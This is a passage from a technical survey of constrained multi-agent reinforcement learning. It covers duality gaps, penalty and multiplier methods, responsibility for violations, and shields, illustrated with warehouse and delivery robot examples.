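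The counterexample is a cooperative game. Two agents earn 3 if both choose option 1, 4 if both choose option 2, and 2 otherwise. Both choosing option 2 also incurs a cost of 1, and the average cost must not exceed 0.5. The best product policy (one in which the agents choose independently) earns about 3.09 within this limit, while the multiplier method computes 3.5. At the penalty weight that gives this value, "always 1" and "always 2" are equally good, so the method may return "always 2", which violates the constraint.

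As an alternative, Alatur and colleagues propose an algorithm that starts from a joint policy satisfying the constraints and changes one agent's policy at a time. Each agent calculates how much it could gain without breaking a constraint if the others keep their policies, and only the agent with the largest gain switches. The algorithm stops when no agent can gain more than a small amount. Each step is a single-agent constrained problem, so the duality gap doesn't arise.

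The algorithm provably reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, but that equilibrium can be poor for the team. If the crate robots start at rest, neither can earn anything by lifting alone, so they rest forever. If both start by lifting with probability 0.1, one of them raises its probability to 0.444, which uses up the remaining power. The team then earns 0.044, about half of what independent robots could achieve.

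### Two theorems that claim the opposite

Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, claim that the duality gap is zero for a broad class of teams. Their agents may see only part of the state and can remember their past observations and actions. The paper explicitly rules out common randomness. Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, claim a zero gap for potential games under a strong form of Slater's condition, which requires that each agent be able to bring the team's cost below the limit by itself, whatever the other agents do.

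Neither theorem can be correct as stated, because the counterexample by Alatur and colleagues meets the condition that Feng and colleagues set. Either agent can reduce the cost to zero by choosing option 1, yet the gap is still about 0.41. The crate robots don't meet the condition, because one robot can't save power while the other is lifting. Feng and colleagues adapt their proof from work on correlated equilibria, in which agents can coordinate their random choices. The proof assumes that averaging two permitted policies always gives another permitted policy, which is false when agents randomise independently.

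A one-step version of the crate problem is enough to contradict Khan and Subramanian's theorem. The robots make a single decision, and afterwards there is nothing more to earn or draw. This fits the paper's assumptions, but the robots still reach only 0.086 while the multiplier method computes 0.5. The proof seems to combine two different ways of averaging "always lift" and "never lift". If each robot averages its own policy, it lifts with probability 0.5. The robots remain independent, but they earn 0.25 and draw 0.75. If the team averages the outcomes instead, it earns 0.5 and draws 0.5, but this requires a shared coin. The proof needs the robots to act independently, as in the first case, while their earnings and draw average as simply as in the second.

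The disagreement between the papers therefore depends on whether the agents share randomness. With a suitable shared random signal, both theorems become much more plausible. Khan and Subramanian's model could provide one through the common observation that all agents receive. If that observation included a fresh coin toss, the crate robots could use it. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023), a longer paper by the same researchers, bases a learning method on their theorem, so the method's justification is also in doubt for teams without such a signal.

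Feng and colleagues also claim that if the team picks a policy at random from the training run, its expected violation shrinks towards zero as training continues. This seems too strong, because about half of the single power robot's policies exceed the limit by 0.5 however long it trains. Chen and colleagues' bound on violations under the multiplier method has the same problem.

### Total bans don't require randomness

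The gap in the crate example disappears when the limit is zero, as it does for total bans in general. Suppose each agent draws a complete deterministic plan at random before the episode starts, and the team never breaks the rule. Then every combination of plans that could come up must obey the rule. At least one of these combinations earns at least as much as the average, so the team can use it every time instead of randomising. This works even if each agent sees only part of the state.

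A fixed penalty can also make a combination of plans that always obeys the rule optimal. A finite environment with a deadline has only finitely many combinations, and each one that breaks the rule has an expected number of violations above zero. If at least one combination always obeys the rule, a large enough penalty weight makes every combination that breaks it score worse than the best one that obeys it.

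So the ban on driving during a fire alarm doesn't create a duality gap, but a rule that allows one bump in ten shifts might. The required penalty weight could still be enormous if a high-reward plan leads to a violation only once in a million episodes. The argument is also only about which policy is best, and the agents may not learn that policy.

### Ways to coordinate

The most direct remedy for a gap is shared randomness. *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) uses a referee that picks a joint action at random and tells each agent its part. In a correlated equilibrium, no agent gains by ignoring the recommendation. The crate robots would not need a referee if they had synchronised clocks and identical random number generators. But if the generators fell out of step, the robots would in effect toss separate coins, earning 0.25 and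 drawing 0.75, which breaks the power limit.

The robots can follow a timetable instead of using the coin. If they lift together on every second step, they earn 0.5 and draw 0.5 on average without randomness. This policy is nonstationary, meaning the action depends on the time as well as the state. It works well for repeated lifting, but it can't help with a decision the team makes only once.

Oscillating multipliers cause trouble in ordinary constrained training, but they can also schedule tasks automatically. In *Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning*, Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues (2024) let agents use the oscillation to alternate between tasks with conflicting requirements. Each agent observes the multipliers as part of its state, and they keep changing after training.

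The crate robots would then both lift when λ is below 1 and rest when it is above 1. With a step size of 0.3, λ follows the same path as for the single power robot, so they lift for seven steps and then alternate between resting and lifting. Because λ accumulates the excess draw and never rises above 1.05, the average draw after T steps is at most 1.05/(0.3·T) = 3.5/T above the limit, or 0.035 after 100 steps.

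The agents in the 2024 paper pass multipliers to each other over a communication network and don't need to see each other's states. The paper proves that the method satisfies the requirements and supports this with a simulated monitoring task. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Agorio, 2025) also uses this approach for requirements that depend on the joint state of all agents. Communication delays could still cause problems for tightly coupled tasks. For example, if a delay leaves one crate robot with a multiplier of 0.95 and the other with 1.05, the first lifts alone and wastes power.

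A designer who prefers fixed weights can replace the limit on average draw with a ban on exceeding a budget of 50 units in a shift of 100 steps. The reward would penalise only the power the team draws beyond the budget, and both robots would see how much is left. Without discounting, any penalty above 1 per unit is enough, because an extra lift earns only 1. The robots can lift together for 50 steps and then rest, which earns 0.5 per step on average.

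A full-specification reward can therefore match the shared coin in this example, as long as the robots can see the remaining budget. The rule also becomes stricter, because the team must stay within the limit in every shift and can't offset a heavy shift with a light one. If the battery recharges overnight, the owner wants this stricter rule anyway.

### How large the gap is in practice

The known examples have large gaps. In the first example from Chen and colleagues, the multiplier method computes a total reward of 2, while the best product policy earns 1.25. In the counterexample from Alatur and colleagues, the corresponding values are 3.5 and 3.09. But the researchers built these one-state games to prove that a gap can exist, so the games are poor evidence of how large the gap would be in a warehouse or factory.

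Alatur and colleagues also mention earlier experiments in which Lagrangian methods worked well for cooperative teams despite having no guarantee. This suggests the gap doesn't always matter much, but we can't tell from good performance alone how much better the team could have done with shared randomness.

Measuring the gap exactly requires the best product policy, which is hard to compute in a large environment. A rough test is to train the same team twice under the same limit, once with a random number that all the agents see at every step and once without it. If the team gets clearly more reward with the random number and still meets the limit, independent randomising is lowering its reward. If it doesn't, the gap may be small, or the agents may not have learned to use the number.

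## Constrained learning in teams and responsibility for violations

The duality gap limits what independent agents can achieve with any penalty weights. Even where there is no gap, each agent has to learn which of its actions contributed to a violation. When two robots collide, the designer could penalise only those two, penalise the whole team, or penalise each robot according to the difference its action made. These choices lead to different behaviour, and some work much worse in large teams.

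### A collision between two of eight robots

Suppose eight delivery robots share a building. Robots 1 and 2 enter a crossing in the same step and collide, while robot 3 delivers a parcel and the other five wait. Each robot that collides loses 2, a delivery earns 5, and getting through the crossing earns 0.5. The team's total reward for this step is therefore 5 − 4 = 1. If robot 1 had waited, robot 2 would have got through, and the total would have been 5.5.

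A difference reward is the team's result minus the result the team would have had if this agent had taken a default action and all the others had acted as they did. If the default is to wait, robot 1 receives 1 − 5.5 = −4.5.

| Robot | Individual rewards and penalties | Shared reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (bump) | −2 each | 1 each | −4.5 each |
| 3 (delivers) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
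| 4 to 8 (wait) | 0 each | 1 each | 0 each |

With the shared reward, robots 1 and 2 receive a reward of 1 for a step in which they collided if robot 3 made a delivery in the same step. Such coincidences average out over many episodes, but this takes longer in a larger team. If each robot in a team of eight independently adds the same variance to the total reward, seven-eighths of the variance in robot 1's reward comes from the others. The number of episodes needed to detect the effect of robot 1's own driving grows roughly in proportion to the size of the team.

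Individual penalties avoid this noise, but they leave out the damage to the other robot, so the robots enter the crossing too often. Let p be the probability that another robot enters the crossing. To maximize its own reward, robot 1 should enter if (1 − p)·0.5 exceeds 2p, that is, if p is below 20%. But a bump leaves the team 4.5 worse off than letting the other robot pass freely, so to maximize the team's reward, robot 1 should enter only if p is below 10%.

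The difference reward includes that damage without the noise. It subtracts a result that doesn't depend on what the robot actually did, so any action that raises the robot's reward in a given situation also raises the team's. The two robots together lose 9 for a collision that lowered the team's reward by 4.5, but this is harmless because the aim is to give each robot the right incentive, not to divide the blame.

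The difference reward depends on the default action, though. Suppose robot 4 is waiting in a passing bay, which forces robots 1 and 2 to use the same crossing. If the default is waiting, robot 4's difference reward is zero. If the default is being absent from the building, robots 1 and 2 would both have got through and the team would have earned 6, so robot 4 receives 1 − 6 = −5. Difference rewards can also fail to penalize violations with several causes. If the penalty is applied per pile-up rather than per robot, each robot in a pile-up of three gets a difference of zero for the violation, since the other two would have collided anyway.

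The difference reward also requires a simulator or a learned estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Kahe and Kebriaei (2024), in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, use a similar reward that needs only an estimate. They subtract the average estimated value over the agent's own possible actions, weighted by its current policy, from the estimated value of the joint action. If robot 1 enters half the time, its average in this example is (1 + 5.5)/2 = 3.25, so entering scores −2.25 and waiting scores 2.25.

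In the smart factory, DQN agents with individual rewards violated the full specification less often than VDN and QMIX teams with a shared reward, but the learning algorithms also differed. The constrained algorithms for teams mostly combine a shared reward for the task with individual costs for violations.

### Updating one agent at a time

Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) introduced two such algorithms in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*. In their model, each agent has its own cost functions and thresholds, and its costs at each step depend only on the state and its own action. A collision between two robots that move at the same moment depends on both actions, so the designer has to record it in the next state and assign the cost there.

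The first algorithm, MACPO, has the same name as the paper. It repeats these steps:

1. The team acts with its current policies and records the results.
2. Neural networks estimate the advantage of each action, which is how much better it is than the policy's average. There is one estimate for the team's reward and one for each agent's cost.
3. The algorithm puts the agents in a random order.
4. The first agent looks for the policy with the highest reward advantage, under two limits. Its predicted cost must stay below its threshold, and its new policy must stay close to the old one, within a "trust region".
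5. The next agent does the same, but reweights the recorded data to reflect the policies of the agents that have already changed.
6. If an agent's new policy would exceed its cost threshold, the algorithm tries smaller steps. If the agent can't meet the threshold at all, a recovery step ignores the reward and only reduces the cost.

Updating the robots one at a time, as in step 5, prevents a common mistake. Suppose robots 1 and 2 both usually wait at the crossing. Each can get more reward by entering while the other waits, but if both update at once, both start to enter and they collide. If robot 1 updates first, robot 2 takes into account that robot 1 now enters more often, and learns to keep waiting.

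The cost predictions have no such reweighting. Gu and colleagues instead bound the error with

new cost of agent i ≤ old cost + predicted change + ν·(D₁ + … + D_N), where ν = 4γ·A_max/(1 − γ)².

Here D_h is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence in any state between agent h's old and new policies, and A_max is the agent's largest cost advantage. If every update satisfies the bound and the team starts with a safe policy, the reward never falls and no agent's expected cost exceeds its threshold.

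The sum over all agents makes this guarantee harder to use in large teams. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, ν is 39,600. To keep the last term below 1, eight agents could each change their policy by only about 0.0000032. The experiments on simulated walking robots allowed 0.0065, about 2,000 times as much, and limited only the average change over states. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) also notes, more generally, that sampling error and approximations leave the practical algorithm without a guarantee for every trajectory.

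### Multipliers for each agent

Gu and colleagues' second algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, keeps the sequence of updates but replaces the strict cost limit with Lagrange multipliers, one for each of an agent's constraints. An agent subtracts λ times its cost advantage from its reward advantage, then makes actions with a positive result more likely and the others less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than 20%. Between these small steps, the algorithm updates λ in the usual way.

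With separate multipliers, a robot that often bumps into others becomes more careful without making the rest of the team overly cautious. But each multiplier responds to the robot's cost regardless of what caused it. If others keep driving into a slow robot, its multiplier rises even if it can't prevent the bumps.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that MAPPO-Lagrangian is easier to implement than MACPO and needs less computing time on most difficult tasks, but doesn't guarantee that hard constraints are met. Gu and colleagues tested both on simulated robots whose joints belong to different agents, such as a four-legged "ant" with two agents that each control four joints. The ant incurs a cost when it falls over or comes within 1.8 metres of a wall. Both algorithms quickly brought costs close to zero, even from unsafe starting policies. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned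 more reward than MACPO, but neither beat HAPPO, which has no constraints, on any task.

Complying with the constraints therefore lowered task reward compared with ignoring them. The experiments can't show whether this loss would have been smaller or larger with a full-specification reward, because none of the three baselines had a penalty for violations. They also provide little evidence about responsibility. The ant's cost depends on the position of its torso, so all its agents incur it together, and there is no uninvolved agent to protect from the penalty.

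### What a moving multiplier does to the value estimates

Besides changing what the agents want, a multiplier that changes during training makes their past estimates wrong. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, start from the value of a state under the penalised reward r − λ·c. Since the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, this value splits into

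V(s) = V_R(s) − λ·V_C(s),

where V_R is the expected reward to come and V_C the expected cost. Suppose V_R is 10 and V_C is 3. When λ rises from 1 to 2, the correct value drops from 7 to 4, but a network that has learned only the combined value still gives 7. Tabas and colleagues train separate networks for V_R and V_C and combine them with the current λ, so the new value is available at once.

They prove that using separate networks can reduce the mean squared prediction error. With one constraint, the maximum reduction is the variance of the penalty weight λ multiplied by the average squared cost. An advantage of the full-specification reward is that its penalty weight is fixed, so the variance is zero and there is no such error to correct. Separate networks could also help with a staged reward when the penalty weight jumps.

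The form of the penalty matters too. Tabas and colleagues consider a cost that is negative when the agents are inside a safe area and positive when they are outside. A team that spends half its time one unit inside and half one unit outside has an average cost of zero, so it meets a limit of zero despite being unsafe half the time. They offer two replacements. One counts how often the cost exceeds a tolerance, which limits the probability of a violation. The other limits the average severity of the worst cases, known as the conditional value at risk.

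In the simulation, two agents headed for separate landmarks that they couldn't both reach without leaving the safe area. Over five training runs, the probability penalty and the separate networks each helped the agents learn a safe policy faster. In the severity test, the original penalty made the agents too cautious and lowered their reward. All these versions used multipliers, so the study doesn't compare them with a tuned fixed penalty.

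### Passing messages in larger teams

*Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) addresses team size with SS-MARL, a method that represents agents, obstacles and goals as points in a graph. Links connect each agent to its goal, to whatever it can perceive and to other agents within communication range. For each link, a neural network computes a message from the two endpoints and their relative position and speed. Each agent then adds up its incoming messages using learned weights that sum to 1. Repeating this process lets an agent receive information from its neighbours' neighbours.

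The combined message has the same length however many neighbours an agent has, so the same network works for three agents or ninety-six. SS-MARL then updates the policies in sequence, much as MACPO does. It also extends the recovery step to several constraints, giving more weight to larger violations.

The main test was a navigation task in which every agent had to reach its own goal without collisions. The area grew with the number of agents, so larger teams were no more crowded. Two of the algorithms had a limit of one expected collision per agent per episode. The other two had a collision penalty in the reward, equal to half the reward for reaching the goal. The table shows the average reward, average number of collisions and percentage of episodes in which all agents arrived, over 100 test episodes.

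| Algorithm | Collisions handled by | 3 agents | 6 agents | 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-MARL | Limit | 2,606 / 2.06 / 100% | 4,892 / 4.11 / 93% | 3,622 / 7.00 / 3% |
| InforMARL | Penalty | 2,323 / 3.93 / 98% | 3,477 / 11.65 / 52% | −3,161 / 14.03 / 0% |
| RMACPO | Limit | 1,482 / 7.72 / 87% | −588 / 23.52 / 0% | −3,832 / 38.20 / 0% |
| RMAPPO | Penalty | 1,244 / 10.42 / 96% | 603 / 13.87 / 6% | −1,689 / 38.06 / 0% |

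InforMARL also uses a graph. RMACPO and RMAPPO are versions of MACPO and MAPPO with memory and access to global information. The figures for SS-MARL and RMACPO come from versions in which all agents share one policy network.

This is the only one of these studies with a full-specification reward among its baselines. SS-MARL beat both penalty methods on every measure, and its collisions per agent stayed below the limit of 1. But comparing RMACPO with RMAPPO suggests that the limit was not the main reason. The limit led to fewer collisions than the penalty with three agents, many more with six, and practically the same number with nine. RMACPO with a separate network for each agent had fewer collisions with nine agents (20.03), but no team completed the task. The two methods with graphs did far better than the two without.

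SS-MARL's advantage over InforMARL may partly come from the limit, but the two also differ in how they pass messages. A version of SS-MARL with the same network and a collision penalty in the reward would separate these effects. Du and colleagues tuned the penalty somewhat and report that raising it further didn't improve safety and kept the rewards from converging. They give no figures for other weights and didn't try introducing the penalty later.

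Meeting the constraints also slowed training somewhat. SS-MARL's reward converged slightly more slowly than InforMARL's, which Du and colleagues attribute to SS-MARL's recovery steps, since these reduce only the cost. In a smaller test with two agents, lowering the limit from six collisions to one lengthened the routes and slowed learning. The text doesn't state the total number of training steps.

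Training a large team from scratch still worked badly, with a 3% success rate for nine agents. SS-MARL did much better when Du and colleagues trained it with three agents and then used the same network for larger teams without further training. With 96 agents, it succeeded in more than 90% of episodes, although the agents had 200 steps per episode instead of 100.

This is good evidence that small teams can learn rules that carry over to large ones, at least at the same density, but weaker evidence that the agents comply with the collision constraint. Collisions stayed below five per agent, but five in 200 steps is 2.5 times the rate the agents trained for, and for 96 agents it could mean hundreds of collisions in an episode. If the ban on collisions is a hard constraint, none of these methods comes close to meeting it.

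### Estimating a shared multiplier from neighbours

Enforcing a limit on the whole team's violations normally requires a central coordinator to add up all the costs and send out the multiplier. Kahe and Kebriaei instead let each agent keep its own estimate of the multiplier, adjust it according to its own cost, and then move it towards its neighbours' estimates. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) gives a short version of this update, in which agents average with their neighbours once per time step.

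Suppose four robots form a ring and each communicates with its two neighbours. Their average cost must not exceed 0.3, every estimate starts at 1, and the step size is 1.

| Robot | Own cost | Estimate after own step | Estimate halfway to neighbours' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.275 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.025 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.925 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.175 |

The team's average cost is 0.4, so a central multiplier would rise by 0.1 to 1.1. The four estimates also average 1.1, both before and after the exchange, and repeated exchanges bring them closer together. When some robots have more neighbours than others, simple averaging gives the better-connected robots too much influence, so the weights need correcting.

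Kahe and Kebriaei prove that the estimates converge to a common value and that the algorithm reaches an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best joint policy, because of the duality gap. Their method needs no central coordinator, but each agent still sees the full state and every agent's actions, which becomes impractical in a large building. *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) restricts each agent to information from a limited neighbourhood. The agents have individual constraints and exchange sensitive parameters only with their immediate neighbours, which avoids sharing the multipliers with the whole team.

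The choice between a team limit and individual limits affects who is held responsible. If eight robots have a team limit of 0.3 on their average cost, one robot could have a cost of 2.4 if the other seven had none. A team limit is reasonable for a shared power supply, but not for a rule that every robot must follow.

### Warning the others before a collision

Penalties and multipliers react to violations that have already happened. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) lets agents warn each other in advance. Each agent predicts from its own observations how likely it is to incur a cost within the next few steps. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the agent writes a message on a shared "blackboard", giving a summary of its state, its intended movement, a signal about whether it will yield, and the predicted risk. Before acting, the other agents read up to three messages from agents in similar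 states. The threshold adjusts itself so that agents write in about 5% of steps.

At the crossing, this could make one robot wait before any robot receives a penalty. The agents still learn from a multiplier on the team's average cost, but each one trains its predictor on its own costs, so the predictor warns of dangers to that agent.

Patel and Truong trained five algorithms for three million steps on seven tasks, with three random seeds and a cost limit of 25 per episode. Four tasks rewarded simulated robots for speed while limiting unsafe movement. In these, the agents controlled different parts of one robot, as in Gu and colleagues' tests. The table shows the best average reward at any checkpoint that met the limit, followed by the average cost at the end of training.

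| Task | Agents | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Co2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 2 | 663 / 0.48 | 1,904 / 1.10 | 2,054 / 15.17 |
| Ant | 2 | 493 / 0.53 | 1,315 / 1.39 | 1,418 / 13.82 |
| Ant | 4 | 559 / 1.47 | 1,374 / 1.47 | 1,468 / 11.34 |
| Cheetah | 6 | 1,236 / 25.29 | 1,778 / 2.19 | 1,894 / 8.85 |

Co2PO earned about 7% more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian on each task, but its cost was much closer to the limit. MAPPO-Lagrangian met the limit at the first checkpoint, after 16,000 steps, and no evaluation episode exceeded it. Co2PO needed between 1.6 and 2.8 million steps to meet it, and 29% to 45% of its evaluation episodes exceeded it. These percentages seem to cover all of training, not just the final policy. For a team that learns in a real building, that many violations would be a serious drawback to set against 7% more reward.

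MAPPO-Lagrangian's caution may also come from its settings. Its multiplier started at 0.78 with a step size of 0.00001, while Co2PO's started at 0.1 with a step size fifty times as large. If MAPPO-Lagrangian stayed 23 below the limit, a plain update with its step size would take about 3,400 repetitions to bring the multiplier down to zero. A better-tuned version might have stayed closer to the limit and earned more reward.

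Some evidence suggests that the messages themselves helped. Without the blackboard but with the same settings, Co2PO earned a reward of 1,907 on the two-agent cheetah and 1,365 on the four-agent ant, almost exactly what MAPPO-Lagrangian earned. On the ant, Co2PO earned 1,284 when agents wrote at every step, which was no better than having no blackboard. When Patel and Truong stopped training the risk predictor directly, the ant's reward fell to 566 and its cost rose above the limit.

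The remaining three tasks required robots to reach goals in a shared space, which is closer to the delivery robots' situation. On the easiest task, no algorithm incurred any cost. On the other two, every algorithm exceeded the limit in every evaluation episode, with final average costs between 47 and 87. On the first of those two, Co2PO's cost was 78.77 and MAPPO-Lagrangian's was 56.30. The two algorithms without constraints, MAPPO and HAPPO, trained on the task reward alone, so the comparison again didn't include a full-specification reward. Patel and Truong haven't yet tested how their method works with many agents.

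### Agents with their own interests

If the robots belong to different companies, each robot may be rewarded only for its own deliveries. A shared limit can then let one robot benefit from another's restraint. Suppose the limit is ten violations per shift for two robots combined, and each commits eight. The shared multiplier rises until robot 1, which has less urgent work, cuts its violations to two. The total is now ten, so the multiplier stops rising and robot 2 has no incentive to change. If robot 1 reduces its violations further, the multiplier falls, and robot 2 can gain reward by breaking the rule more often.

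Individual penalties can cause a similar problem. If robot 1 always gives way at crossings, robot 2 is never penalized for a collision and learns to drive in without slowing down. Tabas and colleagues, whose agents have individual goals and a common constraint, leave open how to prevent some agents from giving up more than others to keep the team compliant.

If each robot had its own limit of five violations, robot 2 would no longer benefit from robot 1's restraint. But robot 1 also couldn't pass on any allowance it didn't need, even when robot 2 had an urgent delivery, unless the companies agreed on a way to trade.

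## Constraints that must hold at every step

The limits discussed so far, whether for a whole team or for each robot, apply to averages. A team can meet such a limit and still break the rule in almost every episode. Suppose each of eight robots obeys a rule on 99% of its steps, and violations happen independently. An episode of 50 steps has 8 × 50 = 400 robot-steps, so the probability of an episode with no violations is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. To keep 99% of episodes free of violations, each robot could break the rule on only about one step in 40,000.

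Penalties and multipliers discourage forbidden actions, but the robots can still take them. The fourth answer is to enforce a hard constraint instead of penalizing violations.

### Averages, probabilities and single steps

A designer can state a constraint in at least three ways. Let cₜ be the team's total number of violations in step t.

| What the constraint limits | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
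| Expected total | E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d | Four violations per episode on average |
| Probability | P(at least one violation) ≤ δ | A violation in at most one episode in 100 |
| Every step | cₜ = 0 for all t | No violation at all |

The eight robots average four violations per episode, but the owner can't tell from this average how many episodes are affected. If the violations are independent, 98.2% of episodes have at least one. If the robots commit no violations in 99 episodes and all ignore the alarm throughout the hundredth, the average is also four, but 99% of episodes are free of violations. The share of episodes with a violation can't exceed the average number of violations per episode, so limiting that average to 0.01 guarantees that at least 99% of episodes have none.

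A low average violation rate is a reasonable measure of compliance with a soft constraint. For example, if agents should keep right in the lobby, keeping right on 396 of 400 steps may be good enough. The average is not a reasonable measure for a hard constraint, which must hold at every step.

Averaging over states causes a similar problem. In *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) point out that a safety condition can hold on average while failing in some states, because a wide margin in one state offsets a violation in another. If C is positive when the condition fails, replacing C with max{0, C} prevents this offsetting, because the average of a quantity that is never negative can be zero only if the quantity is zero with probability one. But with a threshold of zero, a Lagrange multiplier can only rise, and training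 tends to become unstable.

### How a shield works

A shield avoids the problem by checking actions before the robots carry them out. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, extended an earlier single-agent method to teams. Their central shield works as follows:

1. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, and a program turns it into a machine that records whether the team has broken it.
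2. The designer supplies a coarse model of the environment, such as how each joint action changes the distance between two robots.
3. The program combines the two into a game. The environment chooses what happens next, the shield chooses a joint action, and the shield loses if the team ever breaks the rule.
4. The program computes the winning region, which contains the states from which the shield can avoid losing forever. It starts with all states where the rule still holds, deletes those from which no joint action is sure to lead to a remaining state, and repeats this until nothing changes.
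5. While the robots run, any joint action that keeps them in the winning region passes unchanged. The shield replaces any other with a safe joint action that changes as few robots' actions as possible.

Suppose robot 1 is waiting in a corridor and robot 2, in the next cell, tries to drive into robot 1. The shield changes "wait, drive" to "wait, wait". It also gives robot 2 a small punishment, so that the learning algorithm registers the mistake.

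A related technique, action masking, removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. This is simple for one robot, but in a team, whether robot 2 may drive forward can depend on what robot 1 is about to do. Separate masks for each robot therefore have to be more cautious than a central shield.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested shields with two agents on four grid maps. From the first episode, every agent earned 100 for reaching its target and lost 1 for a move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent, so the unshielded agents also had a full-specification reward. Some agents used independent Q-learning, and others used CQ-learning, in which agents consider each other only where conflicts arise. The table gives average steps before the slash and collisions after it, from ten runs of 1,000 training episodes each.

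| Map | Independent Q-learning | CQ-learning | CQ-learning, central shield | CQ-learning, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 30.35 / 20.3 | 8.66 / 0.4 | 7.03 / 0 | 7.31 / 0 |
| Pentagon | 46.58 / 11.6 | 10.96 / 0.2 | 12.08 / 0 | 13.20 / 0 |
| MIT | 20.84 / 0 | 42.93 / 0.9 | 28.38 / 0 | 29.96 / 0 |
| SUNY | 34.80 / 72.6 | 13.97 / 0.3 | 11.97 / 0 | 14.02 / 0 |

The collision figures seem to be totals over ten test episodes. If the agents had collided 72.6 times in each episode on the SUNY map, they would have lost 2,178 points per episode, but their average reward was −160.

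The central shield eliminated collisions on all four maps and shortened the routes on three. The test slightly overstates its advantage over CQ-learning, because the agents still chose 5% of their actions at random during testing, so even an unshielded agent with a perfect policy could have collided with the other agent.

The researchers also tried raising the collision penalty without a shield. With independent Q-learning, no penalty reliably prevented collisions, and larger ones made the agents slower. On two maps, the agents stopped pursuing their targets. CQ-learning did better, with few collisions at a fairly low penalty, but it never guaranteed zero collisions.

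### What the designer has to know

A shield's guarantee depends on its model. In *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) object that building a valid shield takes expertise that is hard to find for one robot and harder to find for a team. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues argue that a rough model is enough, as long as it covers everything that could break the rule. In their example, the designers of a robot rescue team know the terrain only from low-resolution satellite images, and the robots still have to learn the details that matter for the task.

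How much the designer needs to know depends on the rule. To build a shield against collisions, the designer needs to know how far a robot travels before it stops. A shield for the fire alarm only has to replace every action with "stop" while the alarm sounds. The smart factory's only hard constraint was of this simple kind, so a shield could have enforced it without any emergency penalty.

### Shields for larger teams

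The computation needed to build a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. On the grid maps, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues couldn't compute one for more than two agents. They instead used factored shields, each covering one area, such as a block of 3 × 3 cells. To cross a border, a robot must request to leave one shield and join the next, and it waits if either shield denies the request. These delays may explain why routes were slightly longer than with a central shield.

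Four agents with factored shields trained for 20,000 episodes without a collision in each of two navigation tasks. Agents trained with the same algorithm but no shield collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other. The unshielded agents earned more reward in the second task, so the paper's conclusion that shields don't compromise learning is slightly too strong.

Factored shields still need information about every robot in their area. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method by Melcer and colleagues that splits a central shield into one local shield per agent. The method starts from a joint action known to be safe and allows an agent another action only if every combination of permitted actions remains safe. Each agent must also be able to determine the shield's next state from its own observations.

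Suppose the two delivery robots are at opposite ends of the empty corridor. The method starts from "wait, wait" and can allow robot 1 to enter, because robot 2 will wait. It then can't also allow robot 2 to enter, because both might enter at once. A central shield would let either robot go first, but the local shields always give robot 1 priority here. Robots that randomise independently had the same difficulty with the heavy crate, since neither could make its choice depend on the other's.

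*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) lets each agent's shield rely on guarantees from other agents, as long as the dependencies aren't circular. In a convoy, for example, each robot can rely on the one ahead not to reverse. But when two robots meet at a crossing, each depends on the other's behaviour for safety, so the method doesn't apply directly.

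Probabilistic shields replace an every-step rule with a limit on probability, blocking actions that carry too much risk. This suits environments where no action is perfectly safe. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) computes the risks while the agent is running, just before each decision. An imprecise shield calculated in advance may block too many actions and keep the agent from exploring properly. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies a probabilistic version for teams. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026), where agents see only part of the state, a learned policy for reaching targets did best when combined with a local shield, and had no collisions.

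### States from which no action is safe

Irrecoverable states, which break no rule but make a violation inevitable, are a problem for shields too. Suppose a robot moving at three cells per step can slow down by only one cell per step. Once it starts braking, it covers two cells, then one, then stops. If it is two cells from the top of the stairs, it will go one cell too far even if it brakes immediately. A shield running from the start would have made it brake earlier, but one switched on at this point can't prevent the violation.

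Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, have the agents learn which states are still safe. A function h(x) is at least zero wherever the constraint holds. The safety value of a state x under a joint policy is the lowest discounted value of h along the path that follows:

V_h(x) = min over t of γ_hᵗ⁺¹·h(xₜ).

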